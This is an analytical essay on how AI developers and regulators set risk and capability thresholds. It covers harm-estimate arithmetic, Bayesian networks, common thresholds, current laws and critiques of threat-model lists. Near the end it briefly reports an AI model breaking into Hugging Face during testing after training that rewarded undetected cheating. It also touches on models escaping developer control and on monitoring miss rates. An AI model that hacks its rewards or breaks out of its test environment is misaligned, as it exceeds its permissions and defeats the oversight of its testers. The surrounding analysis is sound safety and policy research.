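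But breaking an attack into small steps can also make the estimates worse. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed by any route. Once the analyst lists specific routes, the estimate leaves out any route not on the list. Experts may also picture different methods for the same step, so that their combined estimate describes an attack none of them had in mind. Errors in the same direction also compound. If experts underestimate the chance of success at each of six steps by a tenth, the overall estimate will be about half the true value.

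Murray and colleagues' rule is to stop dividing a step when records show how often it succeeds but not how. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on were more sceptical of detail in general. They doubted that the available evidence could support very complex models and warned that detail can create a false sense of accuracy.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe attacks by criminal groups without AI and with AI models at two capability levels, A and B, which correspond to two benchmark tasks of different difficulty.

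| | Baseline | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 240 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Expected harm per year | $20m | $36m | $72m |
| Added harm per year | – | $16m | $52m |

Suppose the limit is $50 million of added harm a year. Estimated harm is well below the limit at capability level A and just above it at level B, so the capability threshold lies between them. If harm rises in a straight line from A to B, the threshold is about 94% of the way to B. A cautious company might set it at A instead, since A is the highest level for which it has an estimate below the limit.

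A test that measured only the chance of success would have missed most of the $52 million increase. With 200 groups making five attempts each, a rise in success from 2% to 3% adds $10 million. The other $42 million comes from the extra groups and attempts.

The same calculation can show which safeguards would be enough. If identity checks on users kept the number of groups at 240, a model at level B would lead to $57.6 million of harm a year. That is $37.6 million above the baseline, so the company could release the model without exceeding the limit.

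Suppose two experts disagree about the chance of success at level B. One says 2%, which means $48 million of harm, or $28 million more than the baseline. The other says 4%, which means $96 million, or $76 million more. The model would be allowed under the first estimate and forbidden under the second, although the experts differ by only two percentage points and agree on everything else.

Averaging their answers gives 3% and $52 million of added harm. This puts the harm just over the limit, which neither expert believes. Murray and colleagues' simulation preserves the disagreement because each run takes all its values from a single expert. With these two experts, about half the runs would fall below the limit and half above it.

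Besides the $50 million limit, the company needs a rule for who has the burden of proof. Level B is forbidden if the company may release a model only when it is 90% confident that the added harm is below the limit, but allowed if it must hold a model back only when it is 90% confident that the harm is above the limit.

Koessler and colleagues advise that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit might require a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. A company might also keep a capability threshold that appears too lax given the estimates, if it has good reason to distrust those estimates or if the capability brings large benefits.

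This is reasonable while two competent experts can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. But it weakens one of their arguments for risk thresholds, that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They would rely on the thresholds more as the estimates improve.

### No record to check against

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models cannot be checked this way, because the catastrophes they cover have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for those catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models. The baseline is also becoming harder to estimate, because as criminals adopt AI for routine work, investigators will find fewer attacks that they can confidently say were carried out without it.

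Risk is easier to estimate for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can base their judgements on decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws. Estimates for biological weapons have to come mainly from structured expert judgement, and the panel needs people who know the weapons and the defences against them as well as people who can interpret a benchmark. The historical record helps a little, because the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high a plausible estimate can be.

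Murray and colleagues reply that a numerical model at least makes predictions that can fail. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage does not change, its makers know something is wrong. A forecast of "significant" uplift is much harder to refute. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before uplift trials and then compare them with the results. One of their models already predicts that once AI models achieve near-perfect scores on a particular benchmark, ransomware attacks per group will rise enough for security firms to notice. Comparing that prediction with actual attacks would be informative, though imperfect because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time. Such comparisons work best for harms that occur often, so they help least with the rare catastrophes for which developers built their frameworks.

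### False precision

A figure such as $52 million looks more exact than the judgements behind it. Some of the inaccuracy comes from assuming that quantities are independent. Attackers probably become more numerous when attacks succeed more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure this link. Suppose that level B in the example brings either 200 groups with a 2% success rate or 400 groups with a 4% rate, with equal probability. The averages are still 300 groups and 3%, but expected harm is $80 million instead of $72 million, because the high values occur together. Jackson and colleagues think such links are common, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at helping it avoid detection. A risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that could be linked.

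Averages also hide rare disasters. If one successful attack in 10,000 cost $10 billion, it would double the average damage per success from $1 million to $2 million. At the baseline rate of 20 successes a year, such an attack would happen about once in 500 years, so it would probably be absent from any record the experts consulted. Murray and colleagues accept that their method is likely to underestimate such risks and recommend modelling them separately, which brings back something like the short list of severe scenarios.

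Several participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop regarded the estimates as lower bounds, because any set of scenarios covers only part of the danger. A lower bound is still useful for comparing safeguards, but a company needs an upper bound to show that its model is below a limit.

One remedy is to build several models of the same danger on different assumptions. Similar results increase confidence, and comparing models whose results differ shows which assumptions matter. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already do this. Jackson and colleagues add that models with very different totals may still rank safeguards in the same order, and for some decisions the ranking is enough. The two experts in the example disagree about whether to release the AI model, but both their estimates imply that cutting the number of groups by a third would cut the harm by a third.

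### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, makes a more ambitious proposal, that researchers use Bayesian networks to set and monitor thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents something uncertain and each arrow represents an influence. In a network for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), one box might represent how convincing AI-written messages are and another how well email filters work. Arrows would lead from both to a third box, for how often an attack succeeds. Each box has a few possible states, and the probability of each state depends on the states of the boxes whose arrows lead into it. When an analyst changes one box, a computer recalculates the rest. The final box might give the probability that the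 risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

Bayesian methods are named after Bayes' rule, which they use to update probabilities. Touzet and colleagues explain that these methods combine an expert's initial belief with whatever limited data exist. If each of the two experts has an even chance of being right, the expected added harm is $52 million. Suppose a trial then produces a result that would be three times as likely if the expert who said 4% were right. The odds move from even to three to one in that expert's favour, and the expected added harm rises to $64 million. Anyone can check this change in the estimate, although a single trial doesn't settle which expert is right.

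Networks can also correct some of the error that comes from treating steps as independent. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the analyst can add a box for skill with an arrow to each of them. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, so the two methods are more similar than they may seem. According to Jackson and colleagues, who include people who worked on each method, the main difference is that SaferAI's follows individual attacks in detail, while the Berkeley proposal models the wider system and includes defences as boxes in the network.

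The Berkeley researchers answer the charge of false precision by saying that a network gives every quantity a range of possible values with probabilities attached, which guards against the overconfidence of a single figure. This is only partly convincing, because an overconfident expert will supply too narrow a range. The researchers also criticise existing thresholds for being strictly yes-or-no, and want companies to monitor how close they are to a limit. This would give earlier warning, but a company must still decide whether to release a model, so somebody has to choose the probability at which the company will withhold it.

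The method has other limits, and its proponents acknowledge most of them. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The tables behind the boxes grow quickly. A box with incoming arrows from five boxes with four states each needs 1,024 sets of probabilities. The network's structure and numbers both need regular revision, and there may not be enough data to fill the network.

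The Berkeley researchers support their proposal by citing ecology, shipping and the chemical industry, where analysts have used such networks with very little data. Those precedents show that the technique can work when accidents are rare. They are weaker evidence that it can work when conditions change quickly, because the way ships collide is fairly stable, while AI models and the people who misuse them change from month to month.

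### The incentive to report a low number

A company that estimates its own risk has a reason to prefer a low figure. At level B, an estimate of 2.9% instead of 3% would reduce the added harm to $49.6 million and allow the release, and nobody could show that the lower estimate was dishonest. Koessler and colleagues recognise that companies could exploit the uncertainty in this way, and that the calculation would make the result look more authoritative.

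They suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders with varied backgrounds. They also suggest dividing the work. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how a model affects planning, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to manipulate the overall estimate. But SaferAI keeps the same experts for a whole risk model, because estimating one quantity helps them estimate the others. A company that divides the work might therefore have to accept somewhat less accurate estimates in return for ones that are harder to manipulate.

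Verification is also difficult because neither companies nor governments know enough to produce a good estimate alone. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

### Choosing the limit

All of this assumes that someone has chosen the $50 million figure, and developers have mostly avoided choosing one. In one of the policies scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nearest thing to a limit was a reference to "severe public safety risks". In reply to the objection that such limits are too hard to set, Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already accept an unstated level of risk whenever they release a model.

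They describe three ways for a regulator to arrive at a figure: look at the risks people accept in ordinary life (such as driving), copy the limits of another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Shipping regulators have tried the last method, taking the ratio of benefit to risk in aviation, with company revenues as the measure of benefit, and applying it to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific advance never reaches the company whose model contributed to it.

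Most regulators seem to have copied existing limits. This has led to some agreement on the risk to any one individual, with many regulators using a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The limits vary much more for accidents that kill many people at once, which are closer to what AI developers worry about. Depending on the industry and country, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

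## The case for common thresholds set outside the companies

Regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but every airline in a country has to meet the same limit. AI developers, by contrast, each choose their own threat models and thresholds, and they usually run the tests themselves. Some researchers and policymakers want an outside body to make at least some of these choices for every large developer. That body could use either of the methods described so far, starting from a short list of severe scenarios or calculating from an accepted level of risk.

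### What goes wrong when each company chooses

In March 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a revised version might reach the actual threshold within months. It said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do about it.

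Advocates of common thresholds compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of whether their products are safe. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would earn money from releasing it. Newman and colleagues doubt that industry bodies are independent enough to solve this conflict of interest, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

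Thresholds that each company sets for itself are also hard to compare. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers help to "novice" actors, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds and names no baseline. Google DeepMind's covers help to actors with low to medium resources and depends on how much extra harm is expected. OpenAI's wording might include a rich amateur but exclude a trained biologist with no money, while Google DeepMind's might do the reverse.

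Outsiders can't resolve such differences from the results, because companies often use private tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper that compared the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons, warns that private tests let a company claim much the same commitments as its competitors while acting on a weaker trigger. Competitors that keep to a stricter trigger then lose time and customers.

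Developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards, described earlier, shows that it also expects competitive pressure and has left itself room to yield to it. A common minimum would limit how far a company could weaken its safeguards under that pressure.

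### Turning several policies into one minimum

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes how to derive such a minimum from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Every company would have to meet the minimum and measure it in the same way, but could be stricter.

The analyst first collects the exact wording of each threshold and checks whether it describes an ability or an outcome, because a model can gain a dangerous ability without adding enough harm to cross an outcome threshold. The analyst also notes whether the company specifies a baseline, then looks for a level at which the companies mean roughly the same thing. This is easier at the lower levels, because some of the higher ones have no counterpart in other companies' policies.

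Next, the thresholds need a shared unit. For deliberate misuse, the paper uses expected yearly harm, measured in dollars for cyberattacks and casualties for biological attacks, and calculates it much as SaferAI does. It then multiplies that harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

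The exposure factor also shows how good a company's safeguards need to be. Suppose that a model would add $20 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it, and that the limit is $1 billion. The safeguards must then reduce exposure to 5% of the public level. The paper breaks exposure into five parts, shown here with invented figures:

| Part of exposure | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Attackers who get access | 20% |
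| Capability they can still use despite refusals and filters | 90% |
| Volume of use that rate limits allow | 50% |
| Misuse that monitoring misses | 50% |
| Leakage, such as theft of the weights | 0.5% |

The first four factors multiply to 4.5%, and adding the leakage brings the total to exactly 5%. If monitoring missed 60% of misuse instead of 50%, exposure would rise to 5.9% and the model would exceed the limit.

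An auditor would therefore need to know how often identity checks let the wrong people through, users get around refusals, and criminals take over legitimate accounts, as well as how well the company protects its weights. The company couldn't satisfy the auditor just by calling its access programme "trusted". But much of this information may not be public, and the paper's own exposure factors are guesses.

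The analyst also has to choose a test. It should leave the best models room to improve, as in SaferAI's method. It should also measure something relevant to the harm, and other groups should have validated it. The auditor needs to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand, because a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one.

The procedure produced a preliminary minimum for cyberattacks and a usable minimum, based on the speed of AI progress, for automated AI research. It produced no minimum for biological weapons because no existing test both met all the requirements and covered a whole attack.

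A common minimum based on the companies' own wording is easier for them to accept, but it also relies on their judgement of where the thresholds should be. If all three have set their thresholds too high, the common minimum will be too high as well. The companies wrote their biological thresholds with mass-casualty attacks in mind, whereas under California law an incident that kills more than 50 people counts as catastrophic. A minimum based on the companies' wording could therefore exclude attacks that are catastrophic under the law.

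Thresholds with similar wording can also differ in meaning. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the company's own lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The paper therefore puts more weight on agreeing what to measure than on agreeing on wording.

### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how such thresholds should work and who should set them. They invited 379 people, most from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The 166 who took part, in September and October 2024, rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some statements. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

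| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set thresholds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
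| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Of all 98 statements, the experts most strongly rejected the one that companies alone should set thresholds. They were also unenthusiastic about leaving thresholds to governments. On average, they were neutral about a joint arrangement, such as governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds within them. That example is close to a common minimum that companies may exceed. The experts preferred panels that would also include academics, civil society and the people affected.

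The experts agreed that threat models should inform capability thresholds (1.05), but also that the lack of accepted threat models makes these thresholds hard to set (1.06). They agreed less strongly that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (0.54).

Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute, followed by whether capability thresholds should determine a pause in development and whether models with downloadable weights need separate thresholds. Private-sector respondents leaned against separate thresholds for these models (−0.42), while the others leaned in favour (0.52). Private-sector respondents were also less keen for companies to notify an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Self-interest could explain this, but so could better knowledge of the burdens such rules would impose. Only about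 a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the gap is based on few people's answers.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that the questions may have implied they were. The word "enforceable" was also ambiguous, since it could describe the threshold itself or the law behind it. The survey is good evidence that experts distrusted self-regulation in late 2024, but it provides little evidence about which common threshold they would have accepted. It also predates both the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

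### What the law requires

By December 2026, governments had done more to make developers publish and follow thresholds than to set the thresholds themselves.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Harm or risks named | Who chooses the capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Severe risks in general | Each company |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Four named risks | Each company, with justification |
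| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Each company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same figures | Each company |

In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They agreed to take input from "trusted actors" but would still set the thresholds themselves.

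The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a signatory must develop scenarios, map out how the harm could occur, and define levels of risk in terms of what the model can do. It must also explain why it considers a given level acceptable. Signatories therefore share a list of risks and a procedure, but they can still set different thresholds.

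California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would not qualify, even though they would total twice the limit. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. These figures define what counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely it must be, or how capable a model must be, before a developer has to act.

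According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow the framework it wrote, not for missing a shared minimum. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without extra safeguards. One had promised safeguards at that level of capability, and the other had set its threshold higher. Only the first has broken its framework, though both releases are equally dangerous. The penalty discourages companies from abandoning their promises under pressure, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

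A duty to meet a common threshold would treat both releases alike. The common thresholds governments have adopted so far mostly concern training compute and determine which models need closer scrutiny. South Korea, for example, uses roughly 10²⁶ operations as one of its criteria, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

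American federal policy was still largely voluntary in late 2026, and several bills to impose mandatory duties had not passed. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, which is different from checking whether its thresholds are set at the right level.

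A recent proposal from California comes closer to a common threshold. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations that it, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet binding.

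The other proposal comes from Anthropic, which has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the figures in SB 53. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To stop the model, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge. The bill would also override some state laws.

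Anthropic's test would apply equally to every covered developer. However, it would work mainly as an emergency measure, because it requires a near-term danger, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards earlier. A developer also drafted the test, so it did not originate outside the companies.

### The same mistake everywhere

If every developer uses the same threat model, they all share its errors. Suppose a regulator decides that lateral movement is the bottleneck in ransomware attacks and makes every company test for it. If criminals then find a way to reach hospital backups without moving through the network, no company's test will detect the new danger. If the companies had chosen their own threat models, one of them might have tested for something else.

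This objection is weaker because developers' existing threat models already concentrate on a few similar dangers, so a common model might reduce diversity less than expected. More people would also examine a common model than would examine any one company's, and a correction would reach every developer at once.

Supporters add that companies could still be stricter than the minimum or cover additional threats. But if competition pushes companies towards the weakest rule, as supporters also argue, most will stop at the minimum, and it will matter a great deal whether the minimum is right. A regulator could allow for this by requiring each company to submit some threat models of its own alongside the common ones. Newman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, so that a moderate error in the threshold doesn't lead directly to harm.

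Moving the decision outside the companies doesn't guarantee agreement on which threats to include. The EU's Code covers manipulation, while Anthropic's draft bill leaves it out. Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Governments agree more than these differences might suggest. The GCSP article finds the same four dangers recurring across rival countries, and they closely match the EU's four. But a body setting common thresholds would still have to decide whether to include others.

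### Who knows enough to set them

Officials may not understand the technology well enough to choose a good threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, acknowledges that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. This is partly why it defends SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies a role in checking them. The report warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. On this view, California should use the law to collect evidence before deciding what stricter rules to write.

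This is a good argument against fixing detailed thresholds in a statute that takes years to amend, but a weaker one against having an expert body set and revise them. Such a body could consult the companies without letting them decide, and it could add knowledge they lack, especially about likely attackers. Public institutions can also do technical work themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models on simulated cyberattacks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* relies on its results.

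California has begun to build outside expertise. One recent law creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But few people are qualified, and companies compete to hire them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. An outside body may therefore depend on people who recently worked for the companies it oversees or soon will.

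### Scenarios too dangerous to publish

A detailed threat model of a biological attack would name the agent, set out the steps, identify the step where most attackers fail and explain what help would get them past it. It would be useful to anyone planning such an attack. Publishing the exact tests causes a smaller problem, because developers could train their models to do well on them without making the models safer.

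Secrecy makes agreement harder. Schuett and colleagues observe that much threat modelling is not public and that developers often give no clear reason why a particular capability would be dangerous. An expert who has read an intelligence report suggesting that a certain step is easier than most people think may favour a strict threshold but be unable to tell her colleagues why. They will reasonably discount her opinion, and the disagreement will look like a matter of judgement even though it arises from information they don't have. Nobody knows how much of the dispute about threat models has this cause.

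One solution is for developers and intelligence agencies to share their full scenarios and test results confidentially with a public institute, where staff with security clearance would compare them. The institute could publish the type of attacker, the size of the harm, the capability that matters and its verdict on each model, but withhold the agent used and the methods. For instance, the public would learn that a threshold concerned amateurs who needed help with laboratory work, without learning what that work was.

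Parts of such a system exist. In June 2026, an American executive order told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The scheme focuses on cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licensing. The GCSP article predicts that governments will classify some evaluations, while scientists could standardise others for open international use.

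Confidential sharing loses part of the benefit of common thresholds, since outsiders would again have to accept a verdict they can't check. The verdict would come from an institute with no product to sell, which is an improvement, but an institute can still make mistakes or come under political pressure. Having two institutes assess the same scenario separately would help. The need for secrecy also varies between risks. A threshold based on the speed of AI progress can rely on published benchmark scores, while one for biological weapons needs much more secrecy.

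International agreement is even harder, because a government willing to show a weapons scenario to its own institute may refuse to show it to a rival country's institute. Countries that distrust each other might still agree on which harms to prevent and on some shared tests, while keeping their most detailed threat models private.

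## The case that no list of scenarios covers a general-purpose system

Companies, regulators and international bodies that set thresholds usually start from a list of ways an AI model could cause harm. Some critics think no such list can adequately cover a general-purpose system. If they are right, a developer could release a dangerous model that falls below every threshold.

### Why generality matters

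The maker of an insulin pump knows what the pump is for, who is likely to use it and where, and the main ways it could hurt them, such as by delivering too much insulin. Product safety standards, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices, rely on this knowledge. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk manager begins by stating the system's intended use, boundaries and operating environment.

New drugs are less predictable, but doctors still mostly know what to look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug that may damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so the main question is how often the drug causes it at a given dose. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count side effects.

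A general-purpose model has no intended use in this sense. People ask the same model to write code, plan a holiday and explain a blood test. Other companies build it into their products and connect it to tools and data that its developer never tested. A single capability can also serve many pathways. A model that is good at finding mistakes in code can help a bank secure its software or help a criminal break into the bank, a hospital or a water company. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

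Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", meaning it concerns questions that aren't tied to a particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control. Capability thresholds are upstream, so a developer can apply them before anyone knows where the model will be used, but for the same reason they leave out most of what a downstream engineer would examine.

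### From 560 combinations to a handful

Possible scenarios multiply quickly even within one field. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI combined five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with lists of targets and methods, which gave 560 combinations. One more type of attacker, such as an AI agent acting on its own, would add another 112.

The researchers narrow these down by past frequency and plausibility, while keeping examples of AI improving attacks, increasing their number, and enabling attacks that used to be impossible. Each of their nine cyber models therefore stands for a wider family of attacks.

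This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the researchers acknowledge that it favours attacks resembling past ones. Experts have suggested that AI could lead to unprecedented combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI worm (a program that spreads by itself). Murray and colleagues think these are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period they model. That argument is weaker for a threshold that a company means to keep for several years.

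Each risk model also has a gap inside it. Analysts who use Bayesian networks normally include a "leak" term, the probability that an event happens by some route they left out of the model. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. In the earlier example, an attacker had two ways into a network that each worked 30% of the time, so the chance of getting in was 51%. If unlisted routes together worked 10% of the time, that chance would be about 56%.

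The hardest part is generalizing from the modelled scenarios to total risk. To set a threshold, analysts must judge how much of the risk from a family of scenarios the modelled one represents, then scale the overall limit to match. Suppose a regulator will accept $50 million a year of added harm from ransomware, and analysts believe hospitals suffer a fifth of it, so they set a limit of $10 million for the hospital scenario. But the estimate of a fifth comes from past attacks. If AI made schools much easier to attack and hardly affected hospitals, the hospital estimate could stay under $10 million while the total passed $50 million. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate total risk, but found that credible estimates needed so much detail that they had to give up some breadth.

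### Harms that add up and capabilities that multiply

Suppose a developer models three pathways and estimates that its AI model would add $30 million, $25 million and $20 million of harm a year through them. Its limit for the total is $50 million. If the developer compares each pathway separately with that limit, all three pass, and it won't notice that together they add $75 million. The true total might be somewhat lower, because the same criminals can't spend the same week on two attacks, or higher, if money from one kind of attack funds another.

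Adding up the pathways accounts only for those on the list. If the developer had modelled just the $30 million pathway, it would have reported a figure well under the limit, so a less thorough developer can look safer than a careful one. To correct for this, Koessler and colleagues suggest that the fewer kinds of harm a developer has analysed, the stricter its threshold should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adopts this suggestion.

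Improvements in capability can compound even more sharply, because an attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The figures below are for an invented attack with two independent steps.

| AI help | Chance of success, first step | Chance of success, second step | Whole attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% | – |
| With one step | 50% | 10% | 5% | 5 times |
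| With both steps | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25 times |

A tester who examined the two capabilities separately would find that each raises the attacker's success rate fivefold. A developer that tolerated a success rate of up to 10% would approve either capability alone, but a model with both would give the attacker a 25% chance of success.

The two capabilities can also be in different models. One company's model might help with the first step and a rival's with the second. Each company could truthfully report a fivefold increase, while an attacker who subscribed to both services would get a 25-fold increase. Raman and colleagues therefore want developers to test models in combination. They cite a study in which a group of open models working together outperformed single models with specialised training.

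Murray and colleagues treat such interactions as a reason to build risk models, since an analyst who models the whole pathway can see when two capabilities that seem harmless separately are dangerous together. The example is therefore a stronger objection to thresholds on single capabilities than to threat models. But the analyst can see the danger only after putting both steps in the same pathway.

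### Risk outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think developers and policymakers pay too much attention to the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

One of their examples is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The text is harmless, but the attachment isn't, and the model never sees it, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Disinformation raises a similar problem. They cite research in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones on vaccine hesitancy, so even a model that never wrote a falsehood could be useful to a propagandist. They make exceptions for a few kinds of output,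 such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testing whether a model can be misused is pointless, because any model can be. They would put most defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. Some critics of military AI go further and accuse developers of lowering the standard a system has to meet by replacing established safety methods with ill-defined ones of their own.

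Kapoor and Narayanan have since developed their position into a case for resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they had already proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the same institute, they argue that restricting models relies on a single chokepoint and gains a few months at most, because models with downloadable weights are close behind the best closed ones. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended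 today, and that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

The argument about missing context is strongest for a chatbot that writes one email. An AI agent that chooses the target, writes the email, takes over the account and copies the data can observe most of what the chatbot could not, so its developer has more chances to train it to stop. Some harms also occur before deployment, as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing, with no malicious user involved.

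Context mattered in that case too. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal attributes the agents' behaviour to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, followed by a test with impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power, a poorly secured environment and the usual safeguards switched off. Better conditions might well have prevented the break-in. But a much weaker model would probably have failed to break in under the same conditions, so the model's capability also contributed. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes judgement.

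Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals also need threat models. They want red teams, testers who play attackers, to give early warning of what AI makes possible. As an example, they describe a step-by-step pathway in which a system gathers information from social media, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, steals information and hides its traces. They also want to measure marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse, and reported in 2024 that open models added little risk by finding software flaws but substantial risk by generating intimate images without consent. That comparison requires knowing how each harm happens and which defences already exist.

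Resilience depends less on prediction, because good backups help a hospital whatever caused the failure. But money for defences is limited, and to spend it well, a government needs to know where attacks usually fail and where they get through. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at the pathway to a biological attack and recommended screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment.

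### Harms with no single incident

Another group of critics accepts the use of lists but thinks developers have put the wrong harms on them. Raman and colleagues revised their list for this reason. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop and written comments, they added harms that build up gradually, and the final version includes discrimination, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption. They now think the most likely serious harm is the combined effect of many AI systems in important areas of life, through workplace automation or large-scale discrimination. They also think a narrow focus on advanced capabilities lets the industry avoid responsibility for those effects.

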